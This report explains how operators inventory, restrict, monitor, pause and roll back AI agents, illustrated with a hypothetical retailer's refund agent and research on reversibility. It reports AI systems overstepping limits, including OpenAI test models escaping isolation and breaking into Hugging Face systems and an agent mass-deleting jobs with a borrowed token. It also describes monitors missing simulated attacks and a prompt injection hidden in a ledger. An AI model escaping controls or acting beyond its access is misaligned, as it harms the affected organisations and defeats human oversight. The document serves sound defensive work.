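The comparison requires an inventory with one entry for each grant the agent holds. In its security guidance for agents, Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner and an explicit purpose. An inventory can apply the same rule to each grant. Part of the refund agent's inventory in month 12 might look like this.

| What the agent holds | Owner | Reason for the grant | What fails without it |
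|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $100, with no daily limit | Head of customer service | Clerks approved nearly every draft | 400 requests a day wait for one clerk |
| Email account in the retailer's name | Head of customer service | Customers wanted an answer the same day | Replies take days |
| Supplier portal login | Purchasing manager | Claims were expiring | Claims stop, and so do deliveries if the warehouse's shared login goes too |
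| Notes on customers, suppliers and exceptions | Nobody | The agent kept repeating questions | Staff must explain past exceptions again |

Whoever approved each grant has to supply the second and third columns, which is much easier on the day of approval than a year later. The access system can list what each account permits, and activity logs can supply the date of last use, which for this agent would be today in every row. The last column is the hardest to fill in because logs don't record dependencies, so the retailer would have to ask the warehouse staff about the shared login.

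An inventory must also cover the access agents get by using other people's identities. Microsoft warns that teams often cannot say whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. The agent that deleted about 200 computing jobs at Anthropic was using an engineer's token, so a list of the agents' own accounts would not have shown that it could delete them.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a further column, in which AI companies list the actions their AI systems may take at each level of human approval or review, including none. For the refund agent, the column would show that refunds up to $100 need no approval and that the remaining clerk decides the rest. It would also have shown the change in month 3, when the agent stopped needing a clerk's approval for some refunds but gained no new system. Chan and colleagues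 consider the list one of the easier measures for a company to start with, but the company must still define which actions matter, collect the permissions from every team and keep the list up to date.

They also advise reading such measures together. For example, a company with fewer researchers could be less able to oversee its AI systems, so a longer list of unsupervised actions is more worrying if headcount is also falling. The retailer could record both the agent's permissions and the number of people who can still process a refund.

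An agent's documented permissions can differ from what it can actually do. While Claude Code's automated checker is on, for example, the software ignores rules broad enough to allow any program, but those rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A reviewer who read only the file would overestimate what the agent can do under the checker, while watching the agent only in that mode would miss the access it regains after a switch. A written policy can be even less accurate. A company might require approval for every command, but 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. It helps to record the policy, the settings and the logged activity in separate columns, and to test a few entries by having the agent's account attempt something it should not be able to do.

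### Removing what correct work does not need

Someone has to decide which access in the inventory to remove. Activity logs identify access that an agent doesn't use, but the agent may also have access that it uses only when it makes mistakes. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to find this access from wrong answers.

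1. The operator tests the system on questions that resemble its real work.
2. For each wrong answer that the system gives often enough to matter, the operator lists the affordances and permissions it would need to carry that answer out.
3. The operator removes those that the wrong answers need and the correct ones do not.

The example is an AI assistant that handles classified notes for a US intelligence agency. An analyst cleared for secret material asks for a summary of a top-secret briefing, and some lines in the notes have no classification marking. The correct response is to leave those lines out of the summary, propose a marking for each, and send the proposals to a human reviewer. The three wrong responses either add markings to the notes without review or include unmarked lines in the summary, and two of them could reveal top-secret material.

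Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong responses might need. Removing two of them, permission to edit markings into the notes and permission to summarise unmarked lines, blocks all three wrong responses. The assistant can still read everything and propose markings, so it can do the job correctly.

At the retailer, a test might show that the refund agent sometimes sends money to a bank account named in a customer's email. Correct refunds go back to the card used for the purchase, so the retailer could remove the agent's ability to pay any other account. If the retailer had relied on logs of past use instead, it would probably have kept that ability, because the agent had been using it.

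The proposal illustrates its method with one question but doesn't test it experimentally, and it assumes that the operator can enforce the restrictions. If the test questions never prompt a particular mistake, the access behind that mistake will look harmless. A permission that one task doesn't need may also be essential to another, so the operator would have to compare the wrong answers with correct performance across all of the agent's work. The method also can't separate good from bad use of the same permission. The refund agent needs email to answer customers, and would use the same account if it leaked their addresses. To prevent the leak, the retailer would need to restrict what an email may contain or who may receive it.

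### Periodic reviews

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, notes that agents' roles accumulate permissions over time. It recommends using software to compare each agent's permissions with its logged activity and list those it has not used. Staff review these findings every week, most severe first, and turn them into assigned tasks. The security team also gets a separate alert as soon as anyone changes an agent's permissions.

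The formal review covers questions that software cannot judge, such as whether an unused permission is necessary for work planned next month and whether an agent's level of access still matches its role in the business. AWS recommends more frequent reviews for agents that can change production data or have broad permissions, and less frequent reviews for agents that only provide information. At the end of each review, staff record the findings, the action they took and a sign-off. AWS warns against reviewing only once a year and against reading the software's findings without acting on them.

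Microsoft describes how an agent's access grows between reviews. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the work expands from finding problems to fixing them, the agent also needs write access, and the team grants more access than necessary instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft wants fresh approval whenever the work changes materially, and tools that analyse an agent's permissions in combination. It also advises operators to practise disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and undoing common mistakes, just as they test any other feature.

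Both companies sell products for this work, and their guidance contains no results on how much access such reviews remove. For an agent like the retailer's, which uses all the access it has, the step in AWS's procedure most likely to help is having a person judge whether that access suits the agent's role. That is also the step where reviewers are most likely to approve existing access out of habit.

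### Credentials that end with the task

A rival approach tries to keep access from building up, so that a review would find little. Matt Silverlock of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes it in *The Agent Access Model*. An agent gets a new credential for each task, and the credential expires by the time the task ends. During the task, the agent's authority can shrink but never grow.

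Silverlock's example is a nightly job that checks a payment company's report against two of a firm's ledgers.

1. A person has already approved a template for this type of job. When the job starts, the system compares the template with the authority of whoever is responsible for it and grants only what both allow. The agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the payment company's support desk and post a summary to the finance team, all within ten minutes.
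2. The agent fetches the report. The software that carries its calls recognises the data as protected and holds it back until every control point has closed the routes to the payment company and its support desk. Only then does the agent receive the report.
3. A ledger entry contains hidden instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the route no longer exists. A separate control on the network would block a direct connection too.
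4. The agent posts its summary in a fixed format of statuses and totals, with no free text that could carry account details.

Nobody, including a manager, can restore the closed routes during the job. Work that needs them has to start as a new task with its own authorisation, and protected data moved to that task keeps its restrictions.

Compared with a standing login, this leaves a permission that the agent no longer needs in place for minutes instead of months. An operator can withdraw the agent's access by issuing no new credentials and waiting for the existing ones to expire. It also doesn't require a person to approve every step, which Silverlock expects would soon become a reflex. But Silverlock gives only a design and a worked example, and doesn't measure how well the design performs or how much legitimate work it blocks. The protection also fails if the agent finds a path that the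 controls don't cover.

### What still builds up

If the retailer adopted this model in month 0, the refund agent would receive about 400 credentials a day, each valid for one refund of up to $100 and expiring by the end of its task. Together they would still allow about $40,000 of refunds a day, so the retailer would need a shared budget as well.

The templates can grow as well. Silverlock's system reviews the activity log and suggests removing permissions that many successful runs have not used. It can also suggest wider permissions when refusals keep causing legitimate work to fail. A person must approve each change, which applies only to later tasks. Silverlock warns that both kinds of evidence can mislead, since a permission that looks unnecessary may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Even when each change is approved,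 a year of sensible extensions to the refund template could restore the same broad access as before, so the templates would need an inventory as much as the logins do.

Memory carries over from one task to the next. In Silverlock's design, the system examines any restored memory before a task starts, and if it can't classify the contents, the task starts with restricted access or doesn't start. This helps keep secrets from spreading, but it might not catch the refund agent's mistaken note on the returns policy, which contains no secret but would affect every task that loads it.

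The model doesn't cover lasting effects or dependencies. Expiring an agent's credentials doesn't recover money it has already paid out, and five clerks would have left the refund team whether the agent's login lasted ten minutes or a year. The model may also add a dependency, because its central controls must *fail closed*, meaning that agents lose access if the controls break. This is safer for data, but one outage could stop every agent in the company at once, and somebody would have to do their work.

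Agents that serve several people raise a problem that Silverlock considers unsolved. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and an agent in their shared channel looks up the figures to answer Alice. If the agent reuses that answer for Bob, it reveals the figures to him, even though every credential involved was valid. Limiting the agent to data that both may see prevents this but makes the agent less useful.

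### An alarm on ordinary actions

Some things accumulate under any of these schemes, so an operator also needs a way to monitor the total between reviews. Malhotra's team at Anthropic did this for an agent that investigates failed software tests. The agent could open an investigation thread for each failed job, and the team counted the threads it opened per hour. One morning the count rose well above its usual level, and the system paged the engineer on call.

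Each thread was reasonable, because a job had failed and the agent was looking into it. Together, the threads showed that one fault in the shared infrastructure had caused dozens of jobs to fail with the same error, but the agent was treating the failures as separate problems. The team then added an instruction to look for a common cause before opening separate threads, and the agent grouped the matching cases when a similar failure happened later. Malhotra reports that one such written instruction works about 80% of the time, so it can supplement a hard limit but not replace one.

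Malhotra compares a tripwire to a smoke detector and a rate limit to a lock. A tripwire raises an alarm without blocking the action, so it suits actions that are easy to correct. It needs a count that the agent can't falsify, a threshold, a person who receives the alarm and something for that person to do. The threshold also needs review after a successful response. Once the agent groups related failures, its normal number of threads will fall, and the old threshold may be too high to reveal the next problem.

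Claude Code has a tripwire with fixed thresholds. If its checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent automatically goes back to asking the user for approval. The session limit catches blocked actions that are spread out, which the limit on consecutive blocks would miss. However, most of the 1,053 testers said yes to this kind of approval prompt without noticing the danger.

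Some totals are hard to count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes reached an unacceptable result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole session so far and judges where it is heading. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if they decide the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

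All these alarms respond to what an agent does. AWS's alerts come closer to tracking accumulated access, but they report each change to an agent's permissions rather than the total. The retailer's security team would have received one unremarkable alert when the agent got its supplier login. To set an alarm on the total, the retailer could count the entries in the inventory that need no human approval, or add up the most the agent could pay out in a day. It could send the alarm to someone other than the managers who granted the access.

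### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

An alarm shortens the correction delay only if somebody acts on it. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen early signs in late May. The people leading the response to a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of those signs, and testing resumed. On July 19, about seven weeks after the first signs, a security alert prompted the investigation that uncovered the activity, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

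OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate comes from applying the system to an incident OpenAI had studied closely, so the system may do worse on a new kind of failure. Better detection would not have been enough, since people had noticed some of the behaviour in May. OpenAI therefore also set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or allow it to restart.

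According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass between the first detection and the pause, not counting the time the monitoring takes to detect the problem.

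The new rule makes pausing the default when there is uncertainty. In July, the tests continued until somebody had enough evidence to stop them. People still have to do the pausing, though OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

The possible harm in that hour depends on the agent. If the refund agent handles its 400 requests over an eight-hour day, it makes 50 decisions an hour and could lose at most $5,000. The cleanup agent at Anthropic deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, and at that rate it could delete about 8,000 in an hour. A person can't respond in time to an agent that fast, so only a limit that works before the action would help.

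These times are targets, and the announcement doesn't report how quickly the teams have responded in practice. It does report that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by late October, alerts passed through four automated layers before reaching people, starting with detectors that read a model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation.

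### False alarms and missed ones

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In 100,000 sessions, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Responders would need about 500 hours to spend the full 30 minutes on each false alarm. Several layers of checking can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people, but each layer can also dismiss a real problem.

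Monitors also miss attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of the monitoring described in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A lower threshold would probably catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

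How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them. OpenAI's session monitor alerts the user, who wants the work to finish and may get used to pressing "continue", much as Claude Code's users got used to approving commands. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI pages separate teams, who have less reason to want a particular run to continue and must justify allowing it.

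The right threshold for an alarm also depends on the response it triggers. Freezing new grants of access disrupts little, so an operator can attach it to a sensitive alarm that is often wrong. Stopping the agent needs stronger evidence because a false alarm then interrupts real work, and the disruption grows as the retailer depends more on the agent. In month 3, the retailer's clerks could have taken over for an afternoon while someone investigated. By month 12, the same pause would leave hundreds of customers waiting, which gives managers a reason to raise the threshold just as the losses the agent could cause have grown.

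## Experiments on undoing what an agent has done

Stopping the refund agent does not undo its refunds, emails, forty replacement orders or changes to the order database. How much of this the retailer can put right depends on the kind of action and on what has happened since. Researchers have begun to test this by making a change, trying to undo it, and comparing the result with the earlier state. One of the most detailed studies is Waghmare and Sufi's, from November 2026.

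### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes according to what recovery would take. The third column below applies their definitions to the retailer.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Changing a private note, after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
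| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Placing an order that the agent can cancel for a $10 fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to the supplier portal | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act without a person's authorisation |

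An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state can be restored exactly, which requires a record of that state, authority to write it back and no outside observers. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

The class also depends on the details of the call, since the same database tool can read a table or erase it. The system classes calls it does not recognise as R4. An operator can lower some calls to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but this does not work for calls that send information to an outsider.

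Reversibility is different from severity. Sending a customer a tracking number is R4 because the customer can't unread it, though a mistake would rarely matter. A supplier order might be R2 and still cost thousands of dollars to cancel. Under the default policy, the refund agent could not send any email by itself, so an operator would also need an estimate of harm, such as the residual-loss prices in the budget simulations.

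### What the counts measure

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard. They put 62.1% in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are R4. Each tool counts once in these shares, regardless of how often agents use it.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and gave ratings for 148. The rating matched the label for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. Sufi disagreed most with the R1 labels, leaving one of the 31 tools in R1 and moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it. Exact restoration may therefore be rarer than the registry suggests.

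Waghmare and Sufi stress that the 51% match rate does not measure accuracy. Sufi, who helped write the study, made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong, because the AI had overlooked an option that lets a search tool write a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, the classes with the most disagreement. Weighting the results by the registry's actual mix of tools would raise the match rate to about 74%, but that would still only measure agreement between two AI-assisted judgements.

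The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs to count how often a policy based on the classes would have required approval. The runs came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the policy would have required approval 1,904 times, or before about 22% of the agent's calls. A simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times. In the retail tasks, the policy would have required about 1.7 approvals per run. At that rate, the refund agent would need about 680 approvals a day, which would encourage the careless approvals seen among Claude Code's testers.

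The class policy seems much better than the simpler rule at flagging attacks. Of 47 runs in which an attack succeeded, the researchers could link 29 to a particular action. The class policy would have asked the user for approval before all 29 actions, and the simpler rule before 18. However, the 11 extra cases all depend on treating retrieving a web page as a way for data to leak. Nobody reran the agents with the policy in place, and a user might have approved the harmful action, so these counts don't show how many attacks the policy would have prevented.

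Refusing all irreversible actions would avoid the prompts but could block useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks for a sequence of steps to undo each proposed change and blocks the change if it finds no good one. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but one larger model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, so they do not reflect any harm the system may have prevented by blocking changes.

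### A colleague's edit and the saved copy

Suppose an agent edits the retailer's returns policy at 9:00 and changes "30 days" to "60 days" by mistake. At 11:00, a colleague adds a paragraph about damaged goods. At 15:00, somebody notices the mistake and restores the copy from just before 9:00. The policy again allows 30 days, but the colleague's paragraph is gone. A test that only compared the restored file with the copy from before the agent's edit would count this as a perfect recovery.

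Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of recovering from such an edit. The first restores the saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

| Later edit by a colleague | Saved copy | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
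|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person to fix | Agent's change removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person to fix | File left for a person to fix |

Each outcome was the same in all four test files. When a colleague had edited the same line, no method could complete the undo automatically without losing the colleague's work. For example, if the colleague had changed the line to "60 days for unopened goods", software could not determine whether the 60 days was deliberate.

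Exact rollback becomes harder with time, even if the backup stays intact, because other people keep editing the records that the agent changed. Suppose each record has a 1% chance of being edited by someone else on any given day. After a month, about 74% of the agent's changed records would still be untouched (0.99³⁰), but after a year fewer than 3% would be (0.99³⁶⁵). Rates will vary between records, and an old invoice may never change again. But restoring an old copy would destroy the most work in the records that people use most.

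### Git, SQLite and unfinished drafts

Other recovery commands failed in less obvious ways. In Git, which stores successive versions of code, one command exactly undid an ordinary commit, or saved version. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same command restored the files but lost the markers recording that a merge was in progress. When a contributor had made a later commit, the command removed that commit from the current history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file remained on disk.

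In SQLite, a small database system, the researchers could undo the creation of an ordinary table by deleting it. If somebody had since added a row, deleting the table restored the database's original state exactly but also erased that row. SQLite's rollback command could not undo a change to existing data, because the tool had made the change permanent before returning. Saving the old value beforehand worked, provided the recovery command first checked that the row still held the agent's value and left the row alone if somebody had changed it again.

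The browser tests checked whether reopening a tab that an agent had closed would recover unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved every keystroke on the computer, the full draft returned in all three. The test methods differed between browsers, so the browser itself may not explain every difference. But closing a tab could be undone in some cases and not in others, so giving the tool a single reversibility class is misleading.

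Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific claims about recovery. The changes happened one at a time on files they had made up, with no outsiders watching. The experiments therefore show that these failures occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often. Recovery could be harder on a live system, where someone may edit a record during the rollback.

### Compensation and delayed commitment

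In 1987, database researchers proposed another approach, the *saga*, for long jobs that cannot be undone by restoring a single saved state. Each step in a saga has a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied this method to plans that several AI agents carry out together.

An action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* therefore records how to reverse each change before making it. For example, it saves a computing cluster's old settings before an agent replaces them. If two agents interfere with each other, the system can undo their changes and reapply them in the right order. On ten workloads where agents competed for the same resources, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, and its correctness stayed within 5% of that baseline. Without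 coordination, the agents passed 13% of trials.

A saga still can't recall a sent email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with *delayed commitment*, which holds back an irreversible action until the rest of the work is settled. Its example is an agent that books a holiday.

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. These go through at once because the agent can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee.
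2. The agent asks to send a confirmation email. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. Atomix checks that every step has finished and that no earlier work on the same bookings is still pending.
4. If all is well, Atomix releases the email. If the flight booking has failed, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

The researchers tested this with emails that should never be sent because the task they were part of had failed. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure.

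| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older methods also let no invalid emails through, but each needed more code for every tool. The percentages depend on the five causes the researchers chose, so sagas won't necessarily fail 80% of the time at a company. The last row is more worrying because somebody has to classify each tool correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that people and AI systems often disagree on the classification.

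In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 when it restored checkpoints, and at most two with the other methods. Checkpoints were therefore about as good as Atomix for completing tasks, although they had let 200 invalid emails through.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays outside effects until the end of a task. It makes local changes in a temporary copy and holds messages until it has examined all the steps together. This can catch an agent that reads a secret key in a log, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel, even if each step looks routine. Cordon stopped violations before they took effect in all 45 workflows that contained them, while defences modelled on existing tools did so in 14. Undoing local changes took a median of about four milliseconds.

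While an action is waiting, the correction delay can be almost zero. Once the system releases it, these designs can only compensate for it. Mohammadi and colleagues intend each transaction to cover a short phase of work, not an entire long-running job. The retailer could hold a supplier order for an hour while it checks the claim behind it, but holding orders for months would defeat their purpose. Even a short delay can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the system releases an email and the payment after it fails, the email has already been sent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes another risk, that users who can rely on rollback may have less reason to monitor their agents.

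### Why a restored agent may repeat its mistakes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own state, such as its conversation and its place in a task. Restoring it does not undo anything the agent has done outside that state. If the refund agent returns to a checkpoint from before it paid a customer, it may pay again, because its restored state has no record of the first payment. *ACRFence* (2026) addresses this with a separate log of irreversible calls. If the restored agent repeats a call, the system returns the recorded response instead of carrying out the call again.

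A restored step can also conflict with later work. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times from an out-of-date calendar and then sends invitations. The system can restore the first step and find new times, but the guests still have invitations for the old time. If later work has already used a step's output, DART blocks the restoration and reruns the whole task. A rerun can't recall the invitations either, so somebody would still have to send a correction. Yang and colleagues prove that a system that permits every technically possible restoration will sometimes produce an invalid result.

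Even without a checkpoint, an agent may not know whether an action succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated payments and other changes that went through but whose confirmation never arrived. Two small models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but on the tasks they could normally complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Software that simply retried failed calls duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. On three tasks, the service could recognise a repeated request by a unique key, and recovery with such keys was perfect. Larger models may reason better about a missing confirmation, but a service that accepts the same payment twice is still a risk with any model.

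### Whether agents can repair their own errors

An operator might hope an AI agent could do the cleanup. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary test tasks, restored the situation just after each error, and let other models continue. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error, keep other data safe, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error.

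The best of the 12 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, managed this in 16% of its runs without help and 27% when given a repair plan. It ran with low reasoning effort, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Some errors also had no possible fix. On errors the researchers had already fixed themselves, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 54% of recoveries when given a plan.

Agents often completed their task without repairing the original error. In one set of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the error in place, including a duplicate payment. In another set, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction. After a cleanup, an operator should therefore check the affected records directly, and check them again later.

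For 30 of the errors, the researchers also traced how long a repair stayed possible. In nine cases, it became impossible as soon as the agent acted. In 14, it was still possible at the end of the session, and the other seven were unclear. In one of the nine immediate cases, a user asked an agent to put a share on a watchlist, and the agent placed an order to buy it instead. The trading system could cancel the order but could not remove it from the records. The test's standard was strict, since many users would accept a cancelled order. Correcting such an error sooner does not make exact repair possible, but it can still prevent a second error.

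### Capabilities that survive the loss of what created them

Even if every action were undone, the agents might be able to do the same thing again. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, argue that removing whatever gave a group of agents a capability may not remove the capability. They imagine a delivery company where planning agents supply routes, checking agents approve them and dispatching agents send out vehicles. At first, a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers start saving approved routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds a region's routes, vehicles still go there because a checker supplies an old route.

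Every agent has stayed within its role, and deliveries have become faster. The supervisor's control still operates but no longer has the intended effect. Han and Boyle distinguish what created the capability (fresh routes) from what sustains it (stored routes and repaired links) and what permits its effects (the authority to dispatch). A gate that requires current permission for each dispatch would still work, as long as every dispatch passes through it.

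The same could happen at the retailer. Suppose the managers want to stop automatic replacement orders, so they cut the stock agent off from the refund agent's returns log. If the stock agent has already stored a pattern of which goods usually need replacing, it may keep ordering them. Withdrawing its authority to place orders would be more reliable than withdrawing its access to the log.

Han and Boyle want at least one authorised intervention to remain effective at every stage of growth. It must keep the chance of a specified harm below a set limit and useful service above a set minimum. Shutting everything down meets the first condition but not the second. The operator should test and install a replacement before an old control stops working. A *revocability record* would list each control, the effects it blocks, the evidence for it and the changes that require a new test. Giving the retailer's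 stock agent a memory would be such a change. The proposal is a research agenda with a hypothetical example, so it provides no evidence of how often controls fail in this way.

### From single actions to a year of them

Tests of single actions are most informative when recovery fails. If an undo command loses data in a clean test with two small files, an operator has good reason not to rely on it in a busy company. Success is weaker evidence because it depends on conditions that can change after the test. In month 0, a wrong entry in the retailer's order database might affect nobody until a clerk reads it. If a stock agent later begins to place orders from that database, the same entry can cause a purchase within minutes. The action then no longer belongs in R1, even though the tool and its label have not changed. Re-baselining could therefore include reviewing the class of each action.

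These tests also start with a known mistake, whereas the retailer would first have to find its mistakes. The refund agent gained its memory in month 9, and the managers discovered the wrong note in month 13. If the note was there from the start, the agent may have handled about 48,000 refund requests in those four months. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or about four years for the one remaining clerk. A log of which stored notes the agent used for each decision could greatly shorten this work. Deleting the note is also not enough. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material the agent derived from it, such as a summary.

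The experiments also leave out dependence. They measured how many seconds or steps software took to recover, with the necessary tools already in place. But much of the retailer's correction delay would come from finding and training staff, and the retailer can measure that time only by having its own staff do the work.

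## Shutdown and fallback drills

A reversibility drill measures the correction delay, which would otherwise be a guess. The drill below uses the refund agent as it stood in month 12, and all its times are invented.

### One day without the refund agent

1. The operations manager leads the drill and picks a Wednesday in a quiet month. The drill covers refunds, customer email and supplier claims. It ends early if deliveries stop for more than an hour or if 150 customers are waiting. Staff know the week but not the day.
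2. Everyone with a part to play writes down how long they expect it to take.
3. At 9:00 the manager enters ten invented orders whose goods never came back, with the refunds going to an account that the retailer owns. The agent pays the first one at once. By noon nobody has noticed, so the manager reports the fault.
4. The remaining clerk wants to stop the agent but isn't sure a clerk may do that. The head of customer service comes out of a meeting and gives the order at 12:50.
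5. An engineer ends the agent's process at 12:52, then searches for work already under way and cancels nine supplier orders that were waiting in a queue.
6. The engineer withdraws the payment credentials and the email account, changes the password of the supplier portal, and tries the old credentials to make sure they fail. Twenty minutes later the warehouse calls, because its software used the same portal login and can no longer book in deliveries. The engineer sets up a separate login for it.
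7. Three of the five former clerks get away from their new jobs for the afternoon. Four people can settle about 33 requests an hour, while 50 arrive. None of them knows how the agent files supplier claims, so the claims wait.
8. At 17:00 the engineer restores the agent with new credentials and a list of the refunds that staff have made, so that it doesn't pay them again. The next morning a clerk approves its drafts before it regains the power to pay.
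9. The manager adds two unlisted dependencies to the inventory. One is the warehouse's use of the login. The other is the finance team, which had been planning its cash from a summary the agent emailed every afternoon.

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First wrong refund | Somebody reports it | 30 minutes | Over 3 hours |
| Decide | Report | Order to stop | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
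| Stop | Order to stop | Agent makes no more refunds | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Revoke | Agent stops | All old credentials fail | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Recover | Agent stops | Staff keep up with new requests | 1 hour | Not by 17:00 |

The refund agent can pay out up to $5,000 an hour. At that rate, the retailer could lose about $3,400 before the agent stopped under the predicted times, but over $19,000 under the measured times. The measured detection time is only a lower limit because the manager gave up waiting. Ending the process took two of the 232 minutes, so a faster off switch would have saved almost nothing. The retailer would gain far more by telling clerks in writing that they may stop the agent. OpenAI's 30-minute targets for raising and checking alerts address the same two slow stages.

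In the last row, at 17:00, about 90 customers were waiting and the number was still growing. In a real emergency, the growing queue would put pressure on the managers to switch the agent back on before anyone had found the fault.

### Tabletop, partial and full drills

A drill like this is expensive, and an operator can learn some of the same things more cheaply.

| Type | What staff do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
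|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an imagined emergency | Unclear authority, missing contacts, gaps in the plan | Real times, lost skills, dependencies nobody knows about |
| Partial | Withdraw one credential, or take the agent off some requests | Whether that control works and how long it takes | The full workload, and problems that arise when everything stops together |
| Full | Stop the agent and do all its work | Times for every stage, and many hidden dependencies | Conditions the drill leaves out, such as an attack at night |

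An hour's conversation would probably have revealed the clerk's doubts about authority, but not the shared login, because nobody in the room knew about it. Partial drills can mislead because they are small. If the retailer took the agent off a tenth of its requests, one clerk could handle those 40 a day with time to spare, and the managers might conclude that the fallback works.

It seems sensible to start with the least disruptive drills and work up to the most disruptive, fixing the problems found in each before starting the next. If the retailer had first changed only the portal password, on a morning with no deliveries due, the warehouse problem would have come up when it could do little harm.

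### Running for 72 hours without AI

The Effective Altruism Forum post on chemical plants and hospitals proposes that institutions prove they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. The retailer receives 1,200 requests in three working days. Six clerks could handle them, but only one remains, and that clerk would end the third day about 1,000 requests behind.

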